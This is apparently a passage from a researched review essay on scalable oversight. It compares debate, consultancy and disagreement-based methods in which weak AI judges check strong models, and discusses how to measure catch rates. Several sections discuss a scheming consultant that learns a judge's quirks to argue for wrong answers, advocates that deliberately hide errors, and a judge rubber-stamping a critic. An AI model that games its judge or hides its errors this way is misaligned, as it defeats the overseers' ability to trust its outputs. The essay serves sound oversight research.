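| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Programs | 74%, 65% | 0.692 | 0.833 | +14.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 63%, 13% | 0.766 | 0.906 | +14.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 61%, 29% | 0.615 | 0.773 | +15.7 |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Programs | 68%, 59% | 0.777 | 0.791 | +1.4 |
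| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Programs | 65%, 52% | 0.741 | 0.739 | −0.2 |

The first three gains are statistically significant and the last two differences are not. With a simpler judge prompt, the gain for the larger Qwen pair fell to 7.3 points, so Elasky and colleagues give the range as 7 to 16.

On the three successful pairs, debate mainly led judges to accept fewer wrong answers. The paper reports that false acceptances fell by 7.3 to 10.0 points while false rejections stayed roughly flat. These figures are shares of all verdicts, including those on right answers, so they understate how much better judges became at catching wrong answers. The catch rate is the share of wrong answers that judges rejected. Each cell below shows the acceptance rate first and the catch rate second.

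| Strong model and judge | Answer only | Open consultancy | Full debate | The critic's own verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 94%, 35% | 95%, 39% | 95%, 67% | 95%, 73% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | about 84%, 60% | 99%, 51% | 100%, 78% | 99%, 78% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.5 | 65%, 60% | 96%, 30% | 99%, 53% | 97%, 49% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 95%, 60% | 93%, 58% | 95%, 58% | 96%, 47% |
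| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 79%, 68% | 84%, 62% | 88%, 57% | 84%, 63% |

On the first three pairs, debate raised the catch rate by 23 to 28 points over consultancy without lowering the acceptance rate. In the 2024 experiment, judges in debate also caught more errors than in consultancy, but they rejected more right answers too. The critic's freedom to agree probably explains much of the difference. The antagonist in 2024 had to attack every right answer the protagonist chose, whereas these three critics objected to only 1% to 5% of right answers.

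The Opus pair's results are less encouraging than its macro-F1 suggests. When Opus 4.5 saw only the answer, it rejected 60% of the wrong answers but also about a third of the right ones. Adding the proposer's defence removed most of those false rejections but halved the share of wrong answers caught. Debate raised that share to 53%, still below the 60% caught from the answer alone. For this pair, compared with showing only the answer, debate with a critic mainly helped the judge recognise right answers.

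On the three successful pairs, judges still accepted between 22% and 47% of wrong answers after a debate. Each of the two puzzle rates is based on fewer than 50 wrong answers, so it could be off by 12 to 14 percentage points.

Julian Michael raised a different worry in the comments on *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a forum post by the same three researchers. Macro-F1 tends to favour a judge whose verdicts are more evenly split, so debate might score better only because its judge says "correct" less often. The researchers replied by calculating scores on the larger Qwen pair's programs for judges who guessed at random but accepted answers as often as the real judges did. These judges would score 0.498 in debate and 0.487 in consultancy, a gap of one point, while the observed gain was 14 points. On the three successful pairs, balanced accuracy also rose by 13 to 14 points and plain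 accuracy by 8 to 11, so the gains on these pairs are not an artefact of macro-F1.

### When does a critic help?

Models are often better at checking an answer than at finding one, but that isn't enough to make a critic useful. It was true of all five strong models, including the two whose critics didn't help. Elasky and colleagues propose a stricter condition. The critic must classify answers better than the judge does when the judge sees only the answer, and the judge must check the critic's claims.

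The first part fits the five pairs well. Going by their published verdicts, the critics beat the unaided judge by about 20, 18 and 12 points of macro-F1 on the three successful pairs. The critic for the smaller Qwen pair beat its judge by less than one point. The gpt-oss critic was about six points worse than its judge, although the paper calls this gap only slightly negative. The gpt-oss critic caught 47% of wrong answers, while its judge caught 60% without help.

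In a further experiment that supports this part of the condition more directly, the researchers gave the larger Qwen pair's transcripts to a new judge, Qwen3.5-122B, the same model as the critic. Macro-F1 rose from 0.692 to 0.805 for consultancy, but only from 0.833 to 0.837 for debate. Debate's advantage shrank from 14.0 points to 3.3 because the new judge could find on its own much of the information the critic had supplied to the old one.

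For the second part, the researchers had Claude Opus read the judges' explanations and record whether each judge had done its own work, such as tracing the program on an input or deriving a puzzle's rule. The table gives the share of correct verdicts in which the judge did such work.

| Judge | Answer only | Consultancy | One critique | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | 94% | 99% | 97% | 98% |
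| Gemini 3 Flash | 78% | 88% | 100% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-20B | 67% | 82% | 16% | 31% |
| Qwen3-4B | 61% | 67% | 25% | 53% |

The two judges that gained nothing from debate checked much less once a critic had spoken. In one case, the gpt-oss critic correctly warned that a program gave the wrong output when its input was zero. The judge replied with a table of checks that listed zero as a case the program handled separately, although the program contained no such instruction. The judge then accepted the incorrect program with 99% confidence.

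This second part of the condition is harder to establish. No person checked Claude's labels, and for the programming problems Claude read only about 20 transcripts for each kind of verdict. Both parts of the condition failed on the same two pairs, so the experiment can't show whether a judge that doesn't check would fail to benefit from a good critic. The gpt-oss judge doesn't seem to have deferred to its critic either. It caught 58% of wrong answers while the critic caught 47%, so it may have largely ignored what the critic said.

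High rates of checking also don't prove that the successful judges reached their verdicts independently. Their macro-F1 ended up within three points of their critics', which could also happen if they had copied the critics. The June 2026 version of *When does debate help a weak judge?* acknowledges that much of the benefit probably comes from the critic's skill, with the judge "likely just rubber stamping". The larger Qwen critic's judge had a recall (the share of cases of a given kind that it labels correctly) of 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong. Some of that drop must come from harder problems, which would mislead both models, but it is still large for judges with such high rates of checking.

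### One program, step by step

Elasky and colleagues illustrate a success with a contest problem called "Construct a tree". The input is two numbers, n and s, and the program has to connect n points in a tree that branches from a single root. Each point's size counts the point itself and all the points that branch from it, and the sizes must add up to s.

The total is smallest when every other point is attached directly to the root. The root then has size n and the other n − 1 points have size 1, so the minimum is 2n − 1, or 5 for three points. The proposer's program rejected only totals below n, so for three points it tried to build trees with the impossible totals 3 and 4. It passed four of the ten hidden tests.

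1. The judge, Qwen3.5-35B, first saw the program without any speeches. It traced the three examples from the problem and one trivial case, found nothing wrong and accepted the program.
2. In the debate, the critic traced five inputs. One asked for two points with a total of 2, which is impossible because two points always give 3. The critic missed this and agreed with the program.
3. While preparing its first speech, the critic worked out the 2n − 1 rule and realised that the program might fail. But its instructions told it not to change position, so it went on defending the program. It told the judge that the program respected the minimum, and mentioned that the reachable totals for three points were 5 and 6.
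4. The judge tried three points with a total of 3. It traced the program line by line and found that it would answer "Yes" and build a tree with a total of 5. The judge marked both the program and the critic's assessment incorrect.

According to the paper's summary, the critic's argument exposed the error, but the critic had officially endorsed the program. The judge still caught the error, and may have done so by testing the critic's false assurance or by reading the critic's doubts. The second is possible because those doubts appear in the saved transcript and the proposer responded to "boundary condition concerns" in its next speech.

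In the paper's other example of a success, a puzzle answered by Opus 4.6, the critic noticed a suspicious copy of the input grid in one corner of the answer. It then talked itself out of the objection and agreed with the proposer. Opus 4.5, as judge, went back to the abandoned objection and rejected the answer. In both examples the judge checked for itself, which is evidence against pure rubber-stamping. The examples also suggest that critics should be allowed to change their minds, because the tree critic found the flaw before its first speech but the debate's rules kept it from saying so.

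### How much of the debate was necessary?

The later speeches added almost nothing. On the three successful pairs, judges who read only the critic's first assessment agreed with judges who read the full debate in 94% to 99% of cases. The shorter version cost between a quarter and a half as much to run. For the smaller Qwen pair, the later speeches turned 104 rejections into acceptances and 28 acceptances into rejections, without making the judge better overall. Elasky and colleagues warn that rebuttals could still be useful in training, where debaters might learn to use them better.

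Debate also uses a second copy of the strong model, so its advantage might have come simply from the extra computing. To test this, the researchers ran a version of the programming experiment with two consultants. Each wrote and defended its own program without seeing the other's, and the judge labelled both. (This differs from the "double consultancy" mentioned earlier, because the consultants wrote their own answers.)

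For the larger Qwen pair, adding a second consultant raised macro-F1 from 0.695 to 0.717. That gain could easily be chance, and the score is still far below the 0.833 of debate. For the smaller pair, macro-F1 fell from 0.694 to 0.638. A second advocate evidently can't replace a critic, but the test was preliminary and covered only programming, and neither consultant examined the other's program. The test also leaves open whether a second model's "agree" or "disagree", without any argument, would have helped the judge as much as the critique did.

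### Sensitivity to the prompt

The original prompt instructed the judge to trace at least one example, distrust the proposer's defence of its own work, demand a specific failing input before rejecting a program, and lean towards "correct" when in doubt. Removing these instructions raised the larger Qwen judge's macro-F1 from 0.692 to 0.774 in consultancy, but only from 0.833 to 0.847 in debate. About half of debate's original advantage over consultancy therefore came from a prompt that hurt consultancy more than debate.

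The researchers suspect that the instructions encouraged the judge to invent bugs. In one debate, the judge rejected a working program that both the proposer and the critic had described correctly. It claimed that a line would overwrite the wrong item in a list, although the line just above prevented that. But removing every false rejection would have raised the consultancy score only to about 0.73, so the simpler prompt must also have helped the judge catch wrong answers.

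With both the simpler prompt and the stronger judge, debate's lead over consultancy fell to 1.9 points, which could be chance. The simpler prompt lowered the gpt-oss judge's scores in every format, partly because the judge began to return verdicts the software couldn't read. A gain measured with one prompt and one judge may not hold with a different prompt or judge.

### Why mathematics was not the main test

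Elasky and colleagues ran trial debates on mathematics but left them out of their main results, because a solution can reach the right number by bad reasoning. Mathematics otherwise seems an obvious third subject, since competition problems are difficult and have definite answers.

In one trial, the problem was to find the largest number of sweets that a class of 25 students might need. The proposer made a short argument for 300, and the critic called it "logically sound" after checking the arithmetic. The official answer was different because the proposer had misread the problem, and the critic had accepted that reading. In another trial, the proposer had to maximise a ratio. It assumed which sequence of numbers was best without proving it, and the critic accepted the assumption. An objection to the missing proof would have been valid, but it would have been marked wrong because the proposer's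 final answer matched the answer key.

In the first version of their post *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal checked whether the models had memorised the answers, using olympiad problems published only in the previous few months. The models still reached correct answers through steps that made no sense. The researchers concluded that a flaw in the reasoning is too weak a sign that the final answer is wrong, and called this kind of mathematics a "near miss" as a test.

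In June they added mathematics to the post after all, using between 721 and 745 problems for each pair. Their macro-F1 scores show why the choice of baseline matters:

| Strong model and judge | Answer only | Consultancy | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.690 |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.746 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.575 |

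Debate clearly beat consultancy for the first two pairs, so the post counts them as successes, but consultancy had made all three judges worse than they were with the answer alone. For the gpt-oss pair, debate only undid that damage, and the smaller Qwen judge did better with the answer alone than after debate. The size of the first pair's gain also depends heavily on which score is used, since macro-F1 rose by more than 15 points and balanced accuracy by only 6.3. Michael's worry about macro-F1 therefore matters more in mathematics than it did for the programs and puzzles.

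### How far the results reach

Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that five pairs are enough to suggest a condition but not to confirm it. Both puzzle pairs succeeded and both failures were on programs, so differences between the tasks, or in the models' general ability, could explain some of the pattern. The researchers recommend that developers test a critic before relying on it. A developer would use a small set of problems with known answers to measure whether the critic beats the unaided judge, and read some transcripts to see whether the judge checks the critic's claims.

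The proposer and critic were also copies of the same model, and the judge was a closely related model. A commenter on the forum pointed out that such models may share blind spots. The researchers thought this likely and planned to try critics from other model families. Consistent with this, in at least 85% of the reviewed cases where a critic endorsed a wrong answer, it had adopted the proposer's framing of the problem.

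Michael's more basic objection was that a critic is not an adversary if it is free to agree and succeeds by being accurate. The procedure sounded to him like "a scaffolded grader", meaning an ordinary grading system with extra steps, and he thought scalable oversight needs adversarial tests. The researchers accepted that their debate is collaborative. Their results therefore apply to mistakes by models that were trying to get the answer right. The catch rate might be much lower if a proposer deliberately hid its errors or a critic helped hide them.

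They also did not train any models on the judges' verdicts, so they could not test whether the higher catch rate would persist once the proposer and critic had learned what the judge tends to accept. No one seems to have independently replicated the experiment yet. The nearest result is from a 2026 study by Gould and colleagues. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) reports that adding rounds of criticism improved accuracy in that study too, but that optimising the critic through self-play added little.

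## Does giving more weight to hard problems repair the measurement?

Elasky and colleagues found enough wrong answers by choosing problems that strong models often fail. An experimenter who already has a large set of easy problems might prefer to keep it and make the difficult cases count for more. "Giving more weight to hard problems" can therefore mean three different procedures:

- choosing a harder problem set, so that the advocate makes more mistakes;
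- difficulty weighting, which keeps the set but weights each problem by a measure of difficulty fixed before the judging starts;
- error weighting, which increases the weight of every case with a wrong advocate until those cases make up half the total.

Only a harder problem set gives the judge more mistakes to catch. Both kinds of weighting rely on the mistakes the experimenter already has.

### Error weighting gives balanced accuracy

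Suppose an advocate with p = 0.98 answers 1,000 problems, 980 of them correctly. For the 20 wrong answers to carry half of a total weight of 1,000, each needs a weight of 25. Each right answer gets a weight of 500/980, or about 0.51. The judge's weighted accuracy is then

(0.51 × 980r + 25 × 20w) / 1,000 = (r + w)/2

This is balanced accuracy, which anyone who knows r and w can calculate without weights. It corrects the score for always deferring from 98% to 50% but adds no information about the judge.

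It also makes the score less precise. The statistician Leslie Kish's formula gives the number of equally weighted cases that would be about as informative:

effective sample size = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

Here the effective sample size is 1,000,000/12,755, or about 78. For this weighting scheme, the formula simplifies to 4Np(1 − p), where N is the number of problems. With a thousand problems, the effective sample size is 1,000 when p is 0.50, 360 when p is 0.90 and 78 when p is 0.98.

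Even 78 overstates the evidence on how well the judge catches errors, because w still depends on 20 cases. If the judge catches the error in ten of them, the 95% Wilson interval for w runs from 30% to 70%, with or without the weights.

### One judge with two catch rates

A larger sample would narrow that interval, but w would still depend on which mistakes the advocate makes. Suppose a judge catches 80% of errors on easy problems and 30% on hard ones. If 60% of an advocate's errors are on easy problems, the judge catches 60% of all the advocate's errors (0.6 × 80% + 0.4 × 30%). If only 10% of another advocate's errors are on easy problems, the same judge catches 35% overall.

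Error weighting doesn't correct for differences in how easy the advocates' mistakes are to catch. With an acceptance rate of 95%, the judge's balanced accuracy is 77.5% for one advocate and 65% for the other. Better models probably stop making easy mistakes first, so judges could catch a smaller share of mistakes from one generation of advocates to the next without getting any worse at judging.

Differences in difficulty can even reverse a comparison between protocols. In this invented example, one laboratory tests consultancy and another tests debate with a stronger advocate:

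| | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|
| Catch rate on easy problems | 80% | 85% |
| Catch rate on hard problems | 30% | 40% |
| Share of the advocate's errors on easy problems | 60% | 10% |
| Overall catch rate | 60% | 44.5% |

Debate catches a larger share of errors than consultancy on both easy and hard problems, but its overall catch rate is 15.5 points lower. If the laboratories publish the rates for each difficulty band, a reader can apply both protocols' rates to the same mix of errors. If half the errors are on easy problems and half on hard ones, consultancy catches 55% and debate catches 62.5%.

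Running both protocols on the same problems with the same answers from the advocate is better still, because the mix of errors is then identical and the experimenter can compare the verdicts pair by pair. Suppose the advocate gives 100 wrong answers, of which debate catches 58 and consultancy 47. If these were two separate samples, chance could easily explain the gap. But suppose both protocols catch the same 40 errors, both miss 35, debate alone catches 18 and consultancy alone catches 7. Only the 25 errors that just one protocol catches help to show which is better, and chance would produce a split at least as uneven as 18 to 7 only about 4% of the time.

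Using the same problems makes the comparison between protocols fair, but not the comparison between right and wrong advocates. In Kenton and colleagues' study, judges saw wrong advocates mostly on the harder questions, so some of the difference between r and w may come from question difficulty. Comparing r and w within a narrow difficulty band reduces this problem, provided the band contains enough cases with right advocates and enough with wrong ones.

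### Fixing the weights beforehand

The experimenter can measure difficulty by having the advocate answer each problem 20 times before any judging and recording how often it fails. The oversight session should then use a new answer. If the weights were based on the session's answer, every right answer would get a weight of zero and every wrong one a weight of one, so the score would equal the catch rate. Fixing the weights before judging also stops anyone from choosing them after seeing the results to favour a preferred protocol.

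Suppose the 1,000 problems consist of 900 easy ones, which the advocate fails 1% of the time, and 100 hard ones, which it fails 11% of the time. On average it makes nine mistakes on the easy problems and 11 on the hard ones, so p is still 0.98. Weighting each problem by its failure rate makes a hard problem count 11 times as much as an easy one. The advocate's weighted accuracy falls only to 93.5%, and the effective sample size is about 308. This is a milder correction than error weighting, and a judge who always defers to the advocate would still score 93.5%.

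Unlike error weighting, difficulty weighting also changes the catch rate. The judge from the earlier example, who catches 80% of easy errors and 30% of hard ones, would catch 52.5% of these 20 errors, but the difficulty-weighted catch rate is 33.5%. The unweighted rate describes the mistakes this advocate actually makes, while the weighted rate mostly describes its mistakes on hard problems. Both are legitimate, but a report should include the unweighted rate because readers can't work it out from the weighted one.

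An experimenter who can find more hard problems should use them instead of weighting. If the advocate fails on 11% of hard problems, a thousand of them would provide about 110 wrong answers. However, the result would apply only to hard problems, and nearly half of this advocate's mistakes are on easy ones because it answers so many of them.

Failure rates are an imperfect measure of difficulty. An advocate that fails a problem 5% of the time has about a 36% chance of answering it correctly in all 20 trial runs, which would give the problem a weight of zero. A problem can also be hard to solve but easy to check. Finding the factors of a large number may take a long search, but a judge can check them with one multiplication. Experimenters could therefore also group problems by how often the judge solves them without help.

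A more serious weakness is that a problem with a wrong answer key can have the same failure rate as a very hard one. An advocate that answers the faulty problem correctly every time will be marked wrong every time, and the problem will get the largest possible weight.

### When the answer key is wrong

In the earlier example of faulty keys, only 20 of an advocate's 40 apparent errors on 1,000 problems were real. A perfect judge would reject those 20 answers and accept the other 20, so its measured catch rate would be 50%. A judge who tossed a coin would also get 50%. We could still distinguish the two judges by their acceptance rates, but not by their catch rates alone.

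Error weighting magnifies the damage from faulty answer keys. Each apparent error now gets a weight of 12.5, so the 2% of questions with faulty keys determine a quarter of the judge's score, and the judge earns credit on them by rejecting correct answers.

If the advocate made more mistakes, faulty keys would account for a smaller share of apparent errors. With p at 0.60 and 2% of the keys still wrong, that share would be only 3%. But problem writers are more likely to make mistakes on hard problems, and reviewers are less likely to notice them.

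There are only 40 apparent errors here, so checking each one before calculating w takes far less work than checking every key. Ideally, the reviewer should solve the problem before seeing the advocate's answer. Otherwise, a reviewer who knows that the advocate is usually right may defer to it, and the audit would repeat the flaw it was meant to fix.

### The shortage of hard mathematics problems

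FrontierMath is a collection of original problems that expert mathematicians wrote and checked, and a typical one takes a specialist several hours to solve. Despite the checking, 42% of the problems contained errors, according to *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026), a page by Epoch AI, the research organisation that runs the benchmark. In a correction released on 12 June 2026, Epoch fixed 135 problems and removed 12, leaving 338. Only 43 of those belong to Tier 4, the hardest group.

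Models seemed to fail much less often after the correction. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro solved 50% of Tiers 1–3 and 38% of Tier 4. Mikhail Doroshenko, who tracks benchmark scores in a newsletter, lists the same model at 82.5% and 58.5% on the corrected problems. The problem sets differ slightly and the test settings may have differed too, but the figures suggest that up to two thirds of the model's apparent failures on Tiers 1–3 came from errors in the benchmark.

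Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported that the ranking of models stayed similar while all their scores rose. Faulty problems lower the scores of all strong models similarly, so they may have little effect on a ranking. They can still distort a catch rate, because the experimenter calculates it only from the answers that the key marks wrong.

The benchmark's history also shows how difficulty weights can go wrong. Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*, written before the audit, counted the problems that models had solved at least once in repeated runs. GPT-5 solved 46% across 32 runs. Weights based on GPT-5's failure rates would have treated the other 54% as the hardest problems in the set, though many of them were probably faulty.

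Models soon solved nearly all of the corrected problems. On the day of the correction, Claude Fable 5 scored 87% on Tiers 1–3 and 88% on Tier 4, according to Epoch AI. In September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported a score of 98% on Tier 4, which means one wrong answer whether the test used all 43 problems or only the 41 that remain private. LLM Reference's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, a page that collects scores from elsewhere, lists GPT-6.1 Sol first with 100%, based on Epoch's own test. If that model were the advocate, an experiment on catching errors would have no wrong answers to catch.

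Newer problem sets have the opposite flaw of being too hard. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) tested five AI systems on 68 problems that were still unsolved in August 2026. The systems had to write their proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check each step. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems (3%), and the others solved none. With so few right answers, an experimenter could hardly measure the acceptance rate.

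Lean removes the need for an answer key, though someone still has to translate each problem into Lean correctly. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* says that 50 of the problems already had translations and that Epoch had AI translate the other 18, and these AI translations may contain errors. The problems also may not stay unsolved for long, as Epoch AI (2026) lists 17 that people or AI systems have since solved.

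Problems of intermediate difficulty exist, but marking the answers takes a lot of expert time. *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* (Howlett, 2026) reports that the best model got six or seven of ten research problems basically right in the second round of a test called First Proof. That level of difficulty is useful for a judging experiment, but it gives only three or four wrong answers. Mathematicians met for two days to mark the proofs, and some proofs were so close to the pass mark that the final count was uncertain.

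AI companies are also producing solutions faster than anyone can check them. In October 2026, OpenAI claimed that an unreleased model had solved at least 372 of 4,000 open problems. Only 127 came with code that a computer could check, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026). The other 245 may be correct, but an experimenter can't yet use them as an answer key.

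### Disagreement as a sign of difficulty

Two models can help find difficult problems without an answer key. If they independently give different answers to the same question, at least one is wrong. If the question has two options, one of which is correct, exactly one model is wrong. Disagreement could therefore serve as the low-effort check needed for Michael's suggestion of concentrating supervision on error cases.

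Selecting questions on which exactly one of two advocates is right would also give the judge even odds, because an advocate picked at random from each pair would be right half the time. Assigning roles achieves the same balance but makes models defend answers they may not believe, whereas here any wrong answer is one the advocate chose itself.

Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) used this kind of selection in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, presented in July. They paired GPT-4o with Claude Sonnet 4, and GLM-4.6 with Kimi K2 Thinking. The expert-level, multiple-choice questions came from GPQA, SuperGPQA and Humanity's Last Exam. They kept 620 cases in which the two models disagreed and exactly one was right. Finding the disagreements required no answer key, but checking that one model was right did, because the models could both be wrong in different ways.

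In their version of debate, each model defended its original answer for five turns. In their alternative, Disagreement Resolution, each model looked for the "crux", the premise or step on which the two differed, and then kept its answer or adopted the other's. The exchange ended when they agreed or after five turns, and a weak judge gave the final answer. They also tested double consultancy, in which the models argued without seeing each other's arguments. The table gives averages over three sets of questions, two pairs of models and two judges, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B.

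| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.6% |
| Debate | 49.2% |
| Double consultancy | 57.0% |
| Disagreement Resolution | 62.1% |
| Always trusting the stronger model of the pair | 64.6% |

Disagreement Resolution beat debate in 10 of 12 comparisons. Its average lead was 21.3 points for GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 but only 4.3 for GPT-4o and Claude. Jiang and colleagues write that the two interactive methods generally outperform double consultancy, but their results support this only for Disagreement Resolution, since debate beat double consultancy in only 4 of the 12 comparisons. Tossing a coin to choose between the two models' answers would have scored 50%, slightly more than debate.

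Always trusting the stronger model would have beaten all of these methods on average. A judge would need to know which model was stronger, but developers often know this. When questions are selected by disagreement, a judge no longer gains accuracy by trusting whichever advocate speaks, but can still gain it by trusting the stronger one. An experimenter could prevent that too by keeping as many questions that the weaker model got right as questions that the stronger model got right.

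The results also provide little evidence of how well the judge can catch errors. When the two models agreed, GPT-4o-mini accepted their answer in 605 of 607 cases. More than 200 of those agreed answers were wrong, so it caught about 1% of them at most. Jiang and colleagues call such a wrong consensus an "agreement trap". In each of these cases, one of the two models had started with the right answer, and the discussion led it to abandon that answer. Of the moves recorded for GPT-4o, 50% were from a wrong answer to the right one and 36% were from the right answer to a wrong one.

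The higher accuracy of Disagreement Resolution therefore came mainly from the advocates correcting each other. With stronger judges, debate did about three or four points better. Anyone who wants to use disagreements to test a judge should either stop the advocates from settling them first or report separately how often the judge rejects a wrong consensus.

### Mistakes that models share

Disagreement cannot reveal a mistake that both advocates make. Suppose two advocates each get 20 of 1,000 two-option questions wrong. If their mistakes were independent, they would share fewer than one on average and disagree on about 39 questions. If they shared ten, they would disagree on only 20, and half of each advocate's mistakes would be left out of the test.

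A test that uses only disagreements leaves out the mistakes that both advocates share. These may also be the hardest to catch, because a judge is more likely to share a misconception that two models already share. If half of each advocate's mistakes are shared, and the judge catches 30% of those and 80% of the rest, the test will give a catch rate of 80%, while the true rate for either advocate is 55%.

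*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) defines a measure that fits this problem closely:

correlated wrong-answer agreement = cases where both models give the same wrong answer / cases where at least one model is wrong

In the example with ten shared mistakes, at least one advocate is wrong on 30 questions, and both are wrong on 10 of those, or 33%. Selecting the questions on which the advocates disagree would find the other 67%. An experimenter could estimate the share of shared mistakes on a small set of questions with reliable answer keys before using disagreement to select from a larger set without them.

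*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared large numbers of models and found that two models often gave the same answer when both were wrong. Two related Llama models did so 97% of the time on one collection of tests. A Google model and one from the company Writer did so more than 99% of the time, although neither company had announced any connection between them. Choosing advocates from different developers therefore does not guarantee independent mistakes. More accurate models also tended to share more of their errors, which suggests that disagreement may reveal a smaller share of mistakes as advocates improve.

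*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found the same tendency in a narrower subject. It tested 15 models, and those that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

These figures weaken the case for voting more than the case for using disagreement to find mistakes. At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, so all of them failed on only 1.6%. The best model failed on 9.5%, so at least one other model was right on about five sixths of the questions it missed. Comparing the best model's answers with those of the other 14 would have flagged those mistakes, but presumably also many questions that the best model got right and a weaker one got wrong, so experts would have had more questions to check.

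Agreement between models can also help find faulty answer keys. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared GPT-4.1 with three Claude models on 46 GPQA questions. All four were wrong on six of them, and when GPT-4.1 and a Claude model gave the same wrong answer, both tended to be highly confident. The sample is too small to show how common this is, and the shared answers could reflect misconceptions or flaws in the questions. When several strong models confidently agree on an answer that differs from the key, an expert should check the question before anyone counts the answer as a mistake for the judge to catch.

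## Would advocates still be right if they were trained to persuade the judge?

Every value of p so far comes from a model that wasn't trained on the judge's verdicts, but Roger's open consultant learns from them. This training might make an advocate right more often, because true answers are usually easier to argue for, or less often, because the advocate learns what misleads this judge. The change in p could also differ between debate and consultancy, since an argument that persuades a judge in consultancy may fail once an opponent has answered it.

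### When does the right answer pay?

Roger's argument in *Open consultancy* compares two probabilities. T is the probability the judge gives to the right answer after hearing the advocate's best case for it, and F is the probability the judge gives to the wrong answer after hearing the best case for that. The advocate's reward is T if it argues for the right answer and F if it argues for the wrong one, so an advocate that knows both values and wants only the reward will choose the right answer exactly when T is greater than F. Roger means this to apply even to a scheming model, one that hides aims of its own, because training would push it towards the side with the higher reward.

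Suppose T is 0.90 and F is 0.85 on every question. A judge who accepts any answer that seems more than 50% likely will accept everything, and so will score 50% with assigned consultants. A trained open consultant would always choose the right answer, so the same judge would score 100%. If F were 0.95, the consultant would always choose the wrong answer, and the judge would score zero despite being no more gullible than before.

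If T and F are equal, a scheming consultant can choose the wrong answer without penalty, whereas an assigned one would at least argue for the right answer half the time. Roger replies that a developer who knew the judge could not tell the two cases apart should toss a coin instead of consulting an AI. That is fair, but the developer would have to know which questions the judge cannot do this for.

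Deference creates this situation. A judge who always defers has T = F = 1, so the consultant earns the maximum for any answer and training can no longer improve the consultant. Roger therefore wants the judge to assume Michael's even odds, scoring each argument as if a coin toss, not the consultant, had chosen the side. This is hard to do, given how readily people leaned towards GPT-4's answers in the experiments of Recchia and colleagues.

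### What if nobody can predict the judge?

Roger also used three toy models to argue that open consultancy can beat debate. In the first, each argument has a convincingness score with no upper limit. The right case's score comes from a bell curve with mean ε, and the wrong case's from one with mean −ε. Both curves have standard deviation σ, which is much larger than ε. The right case is therefore slightly more convincing on average, but the judge's reactions are mostly noise.

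In debate, the judge picks the case with the higher score. The right case's score minus the wrong case's has mean 2ε and standard deviation √2·σ, so if ε is a tenth of σ, the judge picks the right answer only 56% of the time. An open consultant that can't predict the noise does better. It always argues for the right answer, because the right case scores higher on average.

The result depends on three assumptions, which Roger calls "somewhat unrealistic". The noise in the two scores has to be independent, the consultant must be unable to predict it, and hearing the two cases together must not change how convincing either one is. The second assumption is very fragile. If the consultant can predict part of the noise, it will sometimes see that the wrong case is going to do better:

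| Share of the noise (variance) the consultant can predict | How often it chooses the right answer |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| 1% | 92% |
| 10% | 67% |
| 50% | 58% |
| All | 56% |

These figures again assume ε is a tenth of σ. Training on a judge's verdicts is a good way to learn that judge's quirks, so a consultant could start in the first row and move down the table during training.

The toy model also varies whose answer counts, taking the judge's verdict in debate and the advocate's choice in consultancy. Roger suggests "distilled debate", in which an expert predicts who would win a debate and the prediction becomes the answer. Under the same assumptions, that would also be right every time. Consultancy's advantage in the model therefore comes from using a prediction that averages out the judge's noise, which open debate can also use.

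In the second toy model, the consultant has to quote from a text, but the judge reads only Spanish and the consultant doesn't know this. If 2% of the texts are in Spanish, a debate judge is right 51% of the time, because it guesses on the rest. The consultant still argues for the truth every time, in case the judge can read the text. But honesty raises its average reward only from about 50% to 51%, a difference that noisy training might fail to pick up.

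In the third toy model, answering the question takes a long calculation whose result nobody can guess in advance. A debater assigned a side has little reason to do the calculation openly, since half the time the result would support its opponent. An open consultant can calculate first and then choose its side. Michael pointed out that a debater free to choose its answer could do the same.

### Does debate change what is persuasive?

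Akbir Khan, lead author on the 2024 study of persuasive debaters, objected in the comments that how convincing an argument is depends on the judge and the protocol. He said he could write a plausible argument that the square root of 3 is rational and another that it is irrational, and a consultancy judge might accept both. In a debate, the judge can choose only one, and the opponent helps the judge find the faulty step.

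T and F, the judge's two probabilities, must add up to 1 in a debate but can add up to anything from 0 to 2 in two separate consultancies. Khan saw no reason to expect T to exceed F in consultancy when the judge knows much less than the expert. If F is higher than T, he argued, assigned consultancy is safer than open consultancy, because a scheming consultant would take every chance to mislead.

Roger agreed that debate would probably work better for very capable models, largely because arguments interact. But he thought it was unclear when this starts to matter and for which tasks, and called it "an empirical question". He had already given a 70% chance that open consultancy, with a consultant trained by reinforcement learning, would beat both ordinary consultancy and debate on reading questions about science fiction stories. He gave the version that reasons before choosing a 50% chance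 of doing the same on GPQA's hard science questions. Nobody seems to have tested either prediction.

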